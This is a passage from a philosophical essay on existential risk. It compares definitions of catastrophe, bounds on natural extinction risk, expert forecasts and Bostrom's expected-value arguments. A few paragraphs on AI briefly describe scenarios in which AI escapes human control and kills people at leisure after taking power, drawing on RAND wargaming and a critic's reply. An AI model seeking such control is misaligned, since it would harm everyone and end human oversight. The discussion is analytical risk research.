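In the same article, Persson and Savulescu write that the end of civilisation "rules out worthwhile life for the rest of the future". This is hard to reconcile with their view that people lived in small groups with simple tools for nearly all of human history. If worthwhile life needs civilisation, none of those people had lives worth living. Persson and Savulescu may mean an end that nobody survives, or one that leaves the survivors in unrelieved misery, but either would be much worse than the loss of cities and electricity.

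Greaves makes one exception that Bostrom doesn't spell out. In a footnote, she suggests that non-sentient AI could replace humanity without this being an existential catastrophe, provided it went on to create large numbers of other beings with high welfare. The machines' own lives would be worth nothing to them, but the future would go well for the beings they created. If these beings lived on Earth, there would be no ultimate harm either.

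Neither concept contains the other. The comfortable civilisation is an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense but not ultimate harm. For the reverse, suppose a million people live in self-sufficient settlements on other planets when a war kills billions of people and all other life on Earth. The war would be the worst thing that had ever happened, and it would be ultimate harm. But it would not be an existential catastrophe if the settlers' long-term prospects were about as good as humanity's had been before the war.

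Ultimate harm doesn't have to be premature, either. When the ageing sun makes the Earth uninhabitable, worthwhile life here will become impossible forever, even if our descendants left long before and are thriving elsewhere. It also doesn't have to make things worse overall. Persson and Savulescu think it reasonable to believe that if certain catastrophic futures were in store, it would be better for all human life to end painlessly first. Suppose such a future held terrible suffering for nearly everyone and good lives for a few. Ending all life beforehand would meet their definition of ultimate harm, because it would prevent those few good lives, but on their view it might still be the better outcome.

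### Loss of freedom as existential harm

Rakić and Ćirković equate the two outcomes and treat both as matters of degree, writing of a "milder form" of ultimate harm and of "a degree of existential harm". They divide humanity's possible futures into three broad regions: extinction, totalitarian rule, and a world of "post-persons", beings with better moral dispositions and a higher moral status than ours. On their account, extinction and totalitarianism both cause existential, possibly ultimate, harm, though totalitarianism causes less. They recommend voluntary moral enhancement as a way to avoid both.

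Rakić and Ćirković argue that freedom is an essential part of being human. Losing it, "either in full or to some extent", therefore already does some existential harm to individuals, and threats to freedom are existential risks "in that sense". They add that if our species survived only by giving up its humanness, its survival would be an oxymoron. They worry that fear of extinction will make people accept any measure that promises safety, a tendency they call the "survival at any cost bias".

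The argument is weakest where it moves from harm to individuals to harm to humanity. Bostrom's classification already covers a person who loses her freedom for life. He classed this as a crushing harm with personal scope, as bad as can be for her but no threat to humanity's future. To argue that many such losses amount to an existential catastrophe, one has to show that they would affect nearly everyone, would last, and would destroy most of what humanity could have become. A law requiring children to go to school restricts freedom "to some extent" but meets none of these conditions, while a worldwide regime of permanent mind control might meet them all.

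Rakić and Ćirković partly concede this. In another footnote, they accept that democratic states can have some illiberal laws without being totalitarian, and that under special conditions compulsory enhancement might not differ drastically from compulsory schooling. If so, whether a loss of freedom amounts to an existential catastrophe depends on how large it is and how long it lasts.

Totalitarianism fits the concept of ultimate harm even less well. Rakić and Ćirković are willing to suppose that a strictly regimented life is worth more than no life at all, and they rank totalitarianism as less harmful than extinction. If such a life is better than no life, it is worthwhile in Persson and Savulescu's sense. A totalitarian world could still cause ultimate harm by making everybody's life worse than non-existence, but the harm would then be due to the misery rather than the regimentation.

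Whether a restriction on freedom would reduce humanity's potential depends heavily on its extent, as a dispute over the "God Machine" shows. Savulescu and Persson imagined this machine as one that could intervene in people's decisions. Rakić and Ćirković call it a "police machine" and describe it as a device that wipes out the wish to do something immoral as soon as it arises. Persson and Savulescu (2016), in *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, describe a computer that prevents decisions to commit morally atrocious acts. They argue that it would leave people with extensive freedom, and that protecting victims justifies the restriction. A machine that stopped only murderers would leave most people's lives and plans much as they are, whereas one that corrected every selfish wish would constantly change nearly everyone and could much more plausibly reduce humanity's potential.

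Rakić and Ćirković have a better argument, which they mention only briefly. A mechanism of repression may sit unused for years, but the longer it exists, the more likely it becomes that somebody will use it disastrously. If the chance were half a per cent a year, it would be about 39 per cent over a century and about 92 per cent over five centuries. The half per cent is invented, and the calculation assumes that nobody dismantles the mechanism or makes it safer. The growing risk gives people who care about existential risk a good reason to fear such a mechanism from the start. But in this argument the loss of freedom is a cause of existential risk, and one would still have to weigh that risk against the disasters the mechanism might prevent.

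Their defence of post-persons is hard to reconcile with this. They expect morally enhanced post-persons to spare ordinary people, but argue that if such beings did judge it right to obliterate us, we would have to accept that, because their moral judgements are better than ours. Replacement by worthy successors may be neither an existential catastrophe nor ultimate harm, so Bostrom, Persson and Savulescu could perhaps agree with them about the outcome. But someone killed for declining the enhancement loses her freedom as well as her life. The paper rejects sacrificing freedom for survival, so it needs to explain why moral superiority could justify taking both.

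### Ultimate benefit and existential eucatastrophe

Persson and Savulescu hold that nobody could provide an ultimate benefit, that is, ensure that there is worthwhile life forever. Cotton-Barratt and Ord nevertheless describe a good counterpart to existential catastrophe, an "existential eucatastrophe", which is an event that leaves much more expected value after it than there was before. They call the chance of such an event "existential hope". J. R. R. Tolkien coined "eucatastrophe" for the sudden happy turn near the end of a fairy tale.

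These claims are compatible, because an event can greatly increase expected value without guaranteeing a good outcome. Suppose humanity has a 10 per cent chance of a future worth 100 and otherwise gets nothing. If some event raises that chance to 90 per cent, expected value rises from 10 to 90. The event is an existential eucatastrophe, even though humanity could still lose everything soon afterwards.

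Persson and Savulescu could still say that such events are rare. In 2024 they wrote that great disasters are much more likely than strokes of luck on the same scale, and that technology has produced weapons of mass destruction but no instrument that could do as much good. Cotton-Barratt and Ord's historical examples don't disprove this. Nobody deliberately brought about the origin of life or, so far as these weren't inevitable, the rise of multicellular life and of intelligence. Greaves adds the industrial revolution, which people did bring about, though with little thought for humanity's long-term future. Her possible future examples are the settlement of space, human enhancement and "friendly" advanced AI.

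Human enhancement is also on that list, and moral enhancement that really worked could be an existential eucatastrophe. Greaves requires a eucatastrophe to raise the future's expected value by an amount comparable to or greater than what it was already worth. Nothing can raise our prospects that much if they already stand at 90 out of a possible 100, but many things can if they stand at 20. So the bleaker Persson and Savulescu's picture of an unenhanced humanity is, the more room it leaves for an existential eucatastrophe.

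Greaves also doubts that pursuing hope is always a different activity from reducing risk. Suppose a proposition that would make the future far better if true has an even chance of being true. If the future is worth 100 when it is true and 10 when it is false, expected value now is 55. That value would rise by 45 if the proposition turned out true and fall by 45 if it turned out false, so the same effort to make it true reduces existential risk and increases existential hope. The two activities differ when one outcome is almost certain. At a 99 per cent chance of the good outcome, expected value is 99.1. Success would add less than 1 point and failure would remove about 89, so failure would be a catastrophe, while success would barely improve on the status quo.

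Cotton-Barratt and Ord distinguished people who try to avert specific threats from people who prepare the world for whatever may come, and associated the second group's work with hope. Greaves finds the connection obscure, because if what comes is another danger, being well prepared for it reduces risk. The examples already overlapped when Cotton-Barratt and Ord announced their report. They cited the Machine Intelligence Research Institute as an organisation that reduces existential risk, then added that it is also seeking existential hope if it aims to build a safe AI.

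The idea of a eucatastrophe offers another way to describe the comfortable civilisation. Cotton-Barratt and Ord observe that Bostrom's definition compares our future with the most optimistic potential we could reach, so failing to achieve a eucatastrophe counts as a catastrophe. They find it more natural to think about events than about things that never happen. If life never arises on some planet, we wouldn't normally say the planet has suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years. Similarly, if a contented society was never likely to settle space, its failure to do so may be a missed eucatastrophe rather than a catastrophe. If it was very likely to settle space until a regime prevented it, "catastrophe" seems the right word, because an enormous amount of expected value has been lost.

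### What the choice of concept changes

Whether someone aims to avoid existential catastrophe or ultimate harm to human beings makes very little difference when the threat is a virus that might kill everyone in the next ten years. People with either aim would pay for safer laboratories, but they would disagree about what to give up for safety.

Suppose a permanent worldwide ban on advanced science would cut the chance of a disaster that ends all worthwhile life from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. Without the ban, there is a 90 per cent chance of a future worth 100. With the ban, humanity would avoid disaster but stay at roughly its present level until the Earth becomes uninhabitable, with 99 per cent probability. Someone who cared only about ultimate harm would support the ban because it makes the disaster less likely. Someone who followed Bostrom's maxipok rule would reject it, because Bostrom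 also counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe, so the ban would make an existential catastrophe certain.

Whether the ban has the higher expected value depends on how much the stagnant future is worth. The expected value is 90 without the ban and 0.99 times the value of the stagnant future with it, so the break-even point is just under 91. If that future is worth 5, the ban is much worse than no ban, and if it is worth 95, the ban is better. A person deciding about the ban therefore needs to know how much a comfortable, unambitious future is worth, and she would miss that question if she only counted disasters of either kind. Persson and Savulescu don't advocate such a ban, and they see almost no chance of undoing the destructive power people already have.

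A permanent dictatorship that kept the peace and left its subjects' lives just worth living raises the same problem. It would protect very well against ultimate harm. But accepting it for that reason would mean treating anything better than a barely worthwhile life as unimportant, and nothing in Persson and Savulescu's argument suggests that they do. They don't even call the loss of all worthwhile life the worst possible outcome, since other futures could contain more suffering. Their definition identifies one kind of disaster and leaves open how to rank the alternatives.

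The case for funding space settlement also depends on which of the two outcomes we want to prevent. A self-sufficient colony could preserve humanity's potential if the Earth were lost, so it reduces the risk of existential catastrophe, but it does nothing to prevent ultimate harm, which concerns only the Earth. Conversely, if a coming war will kill every human, sparing the whales and elephants would do little to save humanity's potential, but it might be enough to keep worthwhile life possible on Earth.

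## Why human-made dangers are thought to outweigh natural ones

Writers on existential risk mostly think that human-made dangers outweigh natural ones, largely because the human-made dangers are so new. Humanity has survived asteroids, volcanoes and other natural dangers throughout its history, which is good evidence that the natural risk of extinction is low. Nuclear weapons have existed only since 1945, and nobody could design a virus until much later, so humanity's long survival is no evidence about the risk from these newer dangers.

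### Two hundred thousand years

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, assess natural risk from humanity's record of survival. Our ancestors lived through whatever nature produced, so that record reflects even hazards we still don't know about, which may be missed when researchers list hazards and add up the risk from each.

Suppose the chance of natural extinction had been 1 in 10,000 every year. Homo sapiens has existed for at least 200,000 years, and the chance of lasting that long would have been 0.9999 to the power of 200,000, or about one in 485 million. The true rate was almost certainly lower. More generally, if a species faces a constant extinction rate μ, its chance of surviving for t years is

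P(survival) = e^(−μt)

If we set this chance of survival to one in a million and t to 200,000 years, we get an extinction rate of about 1 in 14,000 a year. At any higher rate, our chance of surviving this long would be less than one in a million, so Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider such rates almost impossible. Setting the chance to one in ten gives a tighter limit of 1 in 87,000 a year, in which they have only modest confidence.

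The last two rows of the table are not from their paper. They apply the same formula to much shorter records.

| Record of survival | Years | Annual limit, modest confidence | Annual limit, near certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homo sapiens | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Homo sapiens, counting an older fossil from Morocco | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus Homo | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |
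| Farming | about 10,000 | 1 in 4,300 | 1 in 720 |
| Humanity with nuclear weapons | 81 | 1 in 35 | 1 in 6 |

These figures are ceilings, and the true rates may be far lower.

Humanity's long survival may reflect luck rather than safety, because only a species that survives long enough to do science can study its own past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested this possibility with four models of how long a species takes to reach that point. In the simplest, the ability to do science arrives through a single chance event that is equally likely every year. However rare they assume this event to be, the almost certain upper limit on the yearly risk of natural extinction rises only from 1 in 14,000 to about 1 in 12,000.

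If many species like ours typically needed a million years to develop science but died out after about a thousand years, almost all of them would fail to develop it. The few that succeeded would do so unusually early, because the slow ones would already be extinct, and they would typically look back on a record of about a thousand years. A record of 200,000 years would therefore still be good evidence of a low extinction rate.

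The answer fails if every species takes the same time to develop science, say 200,000 years. Any species that developed science would then have a long record of survival, however dangerous its past. The authors find such a fixed timetable implausible. They point out that artwork and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia. Because art isn't science, this evidence is suggestive at best.

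Other species provide better evidence of natural extinction risk than our own survival does, because most of them could have died out without preventing us from being here to observe it. The highest fossil estimate cited for mammals is an extinction risk of about 1 in 560,000 a year for each species, and Homo erectus lasted more than 1.7 million years. Asteroids over five kilometres across hit Earth roughly every six million years. Very large volcanic eruptions may happen as often as every 17,000 years, but humans seem able to survive them. Toba, the most severe eruption of the last two million years, happened 74,000 years ago, and archaeologists have found that communities in South Africa thrived before and after it.

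The limits hold only for risks that have stayed the same or shrunk. *Extinction of the human species* cites the risk researcher Seth Baum, who warns that natural hazards now strike a civilisation with weaknesses our ancestors' societies didn't have. For example, a government might mistake a small asteroid for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues accept this, but reply that if modern conditions more than double a natural risk, most of the total comes from those conditions. This keeps human-made risks ranked above natural ones, partly because it counts the added risk as human-made.

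A more serious gap is that the record of human survival covers only extinction. Hunter-gatherers did not depend on a grain trade, so a disaster that would end civilisation today might have left no trace in it. Farming has lasted ten thousand years, but at modest confidence this is still compatible with a natural risk of losing it worldwide of a little over 2 per cent a century. We therefore have much better evidence that natural hazards are unlikely to kill everyone than that they are unlikely to cause the collapse of civilisation.

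### Eighty years with the bomb

Humanity has lived with nuclear weapons for 81 years. By the same formula, that record is compatible with an extinction risk of almost 3 per cent a year. Nearly everyone thinks the real risk is much smaller, but they must base that opinion on something other than the record, and weapons that nobody has built yet have no record at all.

For a rough comparison, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues take Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even for nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis, and suppose that one nuclear war in a thousand would end in extinction. The risk for that year would then have been at least 1 in 3,000, more than four times their near-certain upper limit on natural extinction risk. Kennedy's odds were an impression formed under great strain, and the one in a thousand is only a supposition. The comparison is therefore a poor measure of the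 nuclear risk, but it shows that a human-made risk can be small and still exceed the natural one.

The upper limit on natural extinction risk, 1 in 870,000 a year, comes to about 1 in 8,700 a century. An estimate of 1 in 1,000 for human-made extinction this century would be optimistic among people who study the subject, but it is still more than eight times that limit.

Some human activities, however, have natural precedents. Cosmic rays constantly collide at much higher energies than particles in accelerators do. This helps put a limit on the risk that an accelerator might create a black hole, or set off some other reaction that would destroy the Earth, as some people feared. Tegmark and Bostrom's *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* starts from an upper limit of one cosmic disaster in a billion years. It combines this with a safety report's claim that nature would trigger such disasters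 at least a thousand times as often as accelerators, and concludes that the accelerators' risk is at most one in a trillion a year. This kind of argument can't reassure us about hydrogen bombs, because their use on cities has no natural equivalent.

### When the calculation may be wrong

One reason to distrust a risk estimate as small as one in a trillion is that the chance of a mistake in the calculation can be far larger than the estimated risk. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) sets out this argument, which Bostrom applied to the first atomic test.

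In one example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that the report is seriously flawed. If it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the catastrophe did happen, by far the most likely explanation would be that the report was flawed.

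Ord and colleagues think one in a thousand may be too low an estimate of the chance that scientists' work contains a serious flaw. One study of a medical database estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though they know that lives depend on it. NASA lost its Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric ones.

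An argument can fail because its underlying theory is inadequate, because its model applies a good theory badly, or because its calculations are wrong. The chance that the argument is sound is the product of three probabilities: that the theory is adequate, that the model is adequate given the theory, and that the calculations are correct. If each were 99.9 per cent, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing.

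A flawed report may have overstated or understated the risk, but when the reported risk is close to zero, the true risk can be only slightly lower and could be much higher. The possible error matters much less for a report that gives a 10 per cent risk. A second, independent argument can reduce the uncertainty. If each argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

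The accelerator debate shows a second way tiny numbers can mislead. Kent's *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* multiplies one of the published safety limits for a collider at Brookhaven, in the United States, by a world population of six billion, which gives up to 120 expected deaths over ten years. No safety officer would approve an ordinary experiment on those terms. The figure is an upper bound, so the real expectation may well be zero, but scientists had offered the limit as reassurance.

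All of this also applies to the survival record. The table's "near certainty" assumes that a constant extinction rate is a good model, and the chance that it isn't must be greater than one in a million. The paper also contains two small errors. It gives the chance of surviving 200,000 years at a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year as one in 200 million, but its own formula gives one in 485 million. It also describes eruptions every 17,000 years as more frequent than its limit of 1 in 14,000, when they are less frequent. Neither error affects the conclusion, which the fossil record of other species independently supports.

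### From a disaster to the last survivor

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of 35 experts, published a study in The Lancet that selected 17 threats from more than 300 potential ones. According to Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity*, the commission finds "extinction potential" in only two of the 17, nuclear conflict and the malicious use of AI, and considers both unlikely. AzerNEWS's *Nuclear war and AI could threaten human survival* wrongly called all 17 "existential risks to humanity", though the list includes obesity, air pollution and childhood malnutrition.

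Explaining how a disaster could kill a billion people is much easier than explaining how it could kill everyone. For a disaster to become an existential catastrophe, it has to happen, cause mass death and bring down civilisation, and then the survivors have to die out or never rebuild. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a large nuclear war this century is 1 in 10, the chance that it starves billions is 1 in 2, the chance that civilisation then collapses everywhere is 1 in 5, and the chance that it never recovers is 1 in 20. The combined chance is 1 in 2,000. Changing only the last guess, from 1 in 20 to 1 in 2, raises it to 1 in 200. Scientists can study the earlier steps with models and history, but they have almost no evidence about the last one because no worldwide industrial civilisation has ever collapsed.

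Most of the deaths in a nuclear war might come from hunger, because smoke from burning cities and oilfields would rise into the upper atmosphere, block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. *Extinction of the human species* reports estimates by Xia and colleagues that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Reisner and colleagues expect less soot and milder effects. Even the higher figure leaves some three billion people alive, and the review concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave the world much less able to cope with anything else. According to Common Dreams, the Lancet commission's evidence includes 22 accidents and 21 close calls with nuclear weapons between 1948 and 2010, and a famine that would reach every region. This is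 good evidence that a nuclear war could happen and be dreadful, but it does not show that one would cause human extinction.

A pandemic could in principle kill more people, because a virus can spread by itself. Natural pandemics have not come close to wiping out humanity. The influenza of 1918 killed between 1 and 5 per cent of the world's population, although epidemics brought by Europeans may have killed 90 per cent of the indigenous people of the Americas. The fear is of a pathogen that people design. In what researchers call a "wildfire" pandemic, so many workers die or stay at home that food, water and power supplies fail. In a "stealth" pandemic, a pathogen with a long incubation period infects most of humanity before anybody notices.

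People on remote islands and in polar stations might survive even a very deadly pandemic, because they can keep visitors away once they know about the disease. A pandemic that killed 99.99 per cent of eight billion people would leave 800,000. The survivors might not be able to rebuild, and a second pathogen or a famine might kill them too.

Mirror bacteria might be harder to escape. Their molecules would be mirror images of those in all existing life, so the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them, as might the predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to research aimed at making them. Nobody has made one, so the evidence consists of biological reasoning. That reasoning is a good reason for the halt, but it is a poor basis for estimating how likely a catastrophe is.

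Climate change could cause mass death through heat, drought, failed harvests and disease, possibly made worse by war. Extinction would require far more warming than scientists expect. Each doubling of carbon dioxide is likely to warm the planet by 2.5 to 4 °C. One model suggests that at 1,300 parts per million, a little over two doublings from the pre-industrial level, a type of cooling cloud might break up and add another 8 °C, bringing the total to roughly 14 to 17 °C. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues cite an older, rough estimate of a 1 per cent chance of 20 °C of warming, at which heat stress would make most of the planet uninhabitable for humans. Toby Ord and William MacAskill both think the direct risk of extinction is very low. Kemp and colleagues reply that researchers have left the worst cases "dangerously unexplored". Both views may be right, since an outcome can be unlikely and still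 receive too little study.

Unlike the other three dangers, AI might need to act through one of them to kill people. In a 2025 report, researchers at RAND, an American think tank, examined whether AI could cause human extinction through nuclear war, pathogens or geoengineering (deliberately changing the climate). The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) summarises their conclusion that AI is currently unlikely to wipe out humanity on its own, but could do terrible damage if someone programmed it to and gave it access to critical systems and the power to make decisions. One of the researchers wrote in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that he still finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns.

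Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* objects that an AI in control of the world would be in no hurry to kill everyone. If people had permanently lost power to it, they might live on for centuries before it killed them, much as conquerors in past genocides could kill at leisure once they were in charge. This is a good objection to treating extinction as a single sudden event, but it still requires an explanation of how the AI would gain and keep control, for which the evidence is weakest. A permanent loss of control could also be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense even if nobody died, so RAND's question about extinction is narrower than his.

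The Lancet commission lists loss of control over AI as a form of malicious use, which is odd because an AI could escape its makers' control without anyone intending harm.

Disasters can also combine. A world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to deflect an asteroid, and researchers who study such interactions think that listing hazards separately misses much of the danger. RAND (2024) assessed six hazards for the US government and found that global catastrophic risk as a whole had been rising and would probably keep rising over the next decade, though it expected no such increase for asteroids and supervolcanoes. Rising risk here means a higher risk of very great damage, whether or not that damage would be permanent.

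### The numbers people give

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom reported that people who had examined the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, and warned that such figures depend heavily on subjective judgement. In a 2008 survey, experts on global catastrophic risk put the chance of extinction before 2100 at 19 per cent.

In *The Precipice*, Ord estimates the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 1 in 10 from AI that doesn't share human aims, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change. He puts all natural risks together at 1 in 10,000 and the total risk at 1 in 6. He says he means only to get the order of magnitude right. According to *Extinction of the human species*, the philosopher David Thorstad has criticised Ord's figures for climate change and engineered pandemics as too high.

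These three totals agree, but they should count for less than three separate opinions, because colleagues who talk to each other every week tend to converge whether or not they are right. Bostrom founded the institute at Oxford where Ord and Anders Sandberg, who ran the 2008 survey with Bostrom, also worked.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited about 80 experts on possible threats, including 32 AI specialists, and 88 superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. Participants made predictions alone, then worked in teams, where they read one another's reasoning and could win $1,000 for the most useful comment. Vox's *An unusual way to figure out if humanity is toast* gives the median estimates for human extinction by 2100 as 6 per cent among experts and 1 per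 cent among superforecasters. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the experts' median was 20 per cent and the superforecasters' was 9 per cent.

Experts and superforecasters disagreed most about the risk from AI. Big Think's *Will AI kill humanity by 2100?* reports that AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 3 per cent, and superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent. Both groups answered before the release of ChatGPT.

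The two groups also disagreed about how likely an engineered pandemic would be to cause extinction, which the tournament defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calculates from the tournament's results that, if such a pandemic happened, superforecasters would put the chance at about 0.2 per cent and experts at about 3.9 per cent. These estimates differ about twentyfold, and nobody has data on this likelihood.

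It is unclear which group to believe. The experts know more about the hazards, but people who already think extinction likely are more inclined to make a career of studying it. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within a few years, and nobody has a record of accurate predictions about 2100. More recent work hasn't settled the matter. CNN's *Researchers warn of 17 global threats to health and humanity by 2100* reports "wide divergence" about AI among forecasters who worked with the Lancet commission in 2026.

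For each threat, the commission estimated how many more years of healthy life people would lose between 2025 and 2100 in a plausible worst case than in a plausible best case, according to World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission*. It avoided ranking threats by their chance of causing extinction. The estimated loss from malicious AI is about 10.4 billion years, roughly the same as from obesity. The obesity figure is based on a great deal of data, whereas CNN notes that the AI figure is theoretical. The two can come out equal only because the count stops in 2100, which excludes the later generations that extinction, unlike obesity, would prevent from being born.

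*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) bases its estimate on the Doomsday Argument rather than on particular hazards. The argument treats each of us as a random draw from all the humans who will ever live. About 100 billion people have been born so far. If trillions more were still to come, we would be among the first, which would be very unlikely, so the argument favours shorter futures. Combined with a model of future births, it gives an extinction risk of about 0.2 per cent a year this century. Many philosophers deny that we can treat ourselves as a random draw from a group that includes people who may never exist. The paper also cites Martin Rees's even odds as odds of extinction, although he was writing about the survival of civilisation.

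| Source | Method | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snyder-Beattie and colleagues | Survival of the genus Homo | Natural extinction, per century | At most about 0.01% |
| Bostrom, 2013 | Report of typical opinions | Existential catastrophe this century | 10–20% |
| Survey of 2008 | Experts' opinions | Extinction before 2100 | 19% |
| Ord, 2020 | His own judgement, hazard by hazard | Existential catastrophe within 100 years | About 17% |
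| Tournament, experts | Forecasts revised after debate | Extinction by 2100 | 6% |
| Tournament, superforecasters | Forecasts revised after debate | Extinction by 2100 | 1% |
| *Apocalypse Now?* | Doomsday Argument | Extinction, per century at 0.2% a year | About 18% |

Only the first row concerns natural causes alone, and it is also the only row based on a long record of past events. The Doomsday Argument gives no information about whether the cause would be human or natural, so the closeness of its estimate to Ord's total doesn't support his table.

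The estimated size of the risk depends much more on whom we believe than the ranking of human-made above natural risk does. Without AI, the human-made risks in Ord's table still total about 9 per cent, some 870 times his figure for natural risk. The superforecasters gave the lowest estimate on the list, 1 per cent, and natural causes could account for only about a hundredth of even that without exceeding the limit implied by the survival of our genus.

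## How much preventing existential catastrophe is worth

Even a 1 per cent risk, the superforecasters' estimate, would justify a great deal of effort if the loss were large enough. The size of the loss depends mainly on whether we count people who don't exist yet.

### Ninety-nine per cent and a hundred

In 1984 the British philosopher Derek Parfit compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. In a passage that Bostrom quotes, Parfit says that the difference between the two wars is "very much greater" than the difference between peace and the war with survivors, though he thought most people would believe the opposite.

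Most people think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99% of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. If we only count deaths, they are right. With eight billion people alive, the first difference is 7.92 billion deaths and the second is 80 million. Parfit thought the second difference was greater because he also counted what would come afterwards. The Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, and civilisation is only a few thousand years old. If we squeezed that whole possible history into a day, the last six thousand years would take up about half a second. Survivors of a war could continue that history, but a war that killed everyone would end it.

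Parfit's comparison assumes that the 80 million survivors would eventually rebuild. If they never did, the second outcome might be almost as bad as the third.

### From a billion years to a number of lives

Bostrom turns Parfit's comparison into a calculation. For simplicity, he assumes that a person's life usually has significant positive value and that two similar lives are worth twice as much as one. He also assumes that a life's value doesn't depend on when it is lived or on whether the person already exists.

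Suppose the Earth can support a billion people at a time for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of human life, or 10¹⁶ (ten thousand trillion) lives of about a hundred years each. This is Bostrom's most conservative figure, since it leaves out space settlement and minds that run on computers.

A millionth of a percentage point is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. The value of reducing existential risk by that much is therefore

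10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶ = 10⁸ lives

So a change in risk far too small for anyone to notice is worth as much as saving a hundred million people.

Bostrom's larger estimate includes minds on computers throughout the part of the universe we could reach. He puts their total experience at 10⁵⁴ years or more, which is 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gives this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being correct, and considers reducing risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, which is 10⁻²⁰:

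10⁵² × 10⁻² × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰ lives

Bostrom writes that the reduction is worth "a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives", or 10²⁰ lives, but his own assumptions give a result ten billion times larger. The correction strengthens his argument, if anything, but it's a little worrying that an error this large doesn't make the answer look any less plausible.

In *Astronomical waste*, Bostrom (2003) had already considered what such numbers imply for technology, and concluded that utilitarians should care far more about safety than speed. Delay still matters, because if a vast and happy population could one day exist, every year of delay means fewer happy lives. But suppose a good future would last a billion equally valuable years. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of the total value, while one more percentage point of extinction risk would reduce the expected value by a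 hundredth of that total, as much as ten million years of delay.

This leads to Bostrom's rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. He intends it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, and he accepts that there are other moral aims. He thinks unrestricted altruism is too scarce to spread over projects that do much less good.

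Maxipok differs from maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Whatever we do, we can't rule out sudden extinction. For example, a change in the state of empty space may have begun in a distant galaxy a billion years ago and be about to destroy us. Bostrom observes that under maximin we should therefore throw a party, because we would have to choose whatever is best if the end is near.

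### People who might never exist

On a person-affecting view, nobody loses anything by never being born, so Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives don't count. Reducing the risk of extinction by one in a hundred million is worth 80 of the eight billion lives of people alive today, and a good charity might save as many. Reducing it by one percentage point is still worth 80 million lives. There is therefore still a strong case for large reductions in risk on this view, but not for preferring tiny ones to almost everything else.

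Human extinction would harm people now alive in ways besides killing them. Handfield's *A good exit* discusses James Lenman's suggestion that learning of imminent extinction would be like planning to have children and discovering that you can't. Samuel Scheffler thinks many ordinary activities matter to us partly because others will go on valuing similar things after we are gone. A person who spends her life on cancer research, for example, has much less reason to do so if there will be no patients.

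But humanity will die out eventually, so some generation has to suffer this loss. Lenman doubts that it matters which one, from an impersonal point of view. Handfield replies that person-affecting reasons still favour delay. If extinction comes a century later, the people who would have been last are better off. Others will be last, but they can't complain about the delay, because without it they would never have existed.

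He admits that such reasoning ignores how bad those later lives might be. Suppose one energy policy would leave people in 2200 much worse off than another. The choice of policy affects who meets whom, so each policy would lead to entirely different people by 2200, and on a strict person-affecting view the worse policy harms none of them. Totalism avoids this problem, but it implies that for any population with excellent lives, some far larger population whose lives are barely worth living would be better. Handfield concludes that accepting any consistent theory means giving up something attractive, so it would be rash to stake everything on the 10¹⁶ lives or to ignore them completely.

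### An hour that nothing could make up for

Totalism also allows happiness to make up for suffering. In *Pessimism about the Future*, Roger Crisp questions this by imagining an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and stop it from ever evolving again. Most people assume that the impact would be very bad overall, but it would also prevent billions of hours of agony. Crisp argues that it is at least as reasonable to think the impact would be good overall, though he doesn't claim that this view is true.

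He suggests that no amount of pleasure, friendship, knowledge or art could make up for even one hour of torture by electric shock, with its terror and humiliation. If that's right, adding happy centuries could never compensate for it. Our descendants might abolish suffering, as Parfit hoped, but that wouldn't be enough either, because somebody will be tortured before they manage it.

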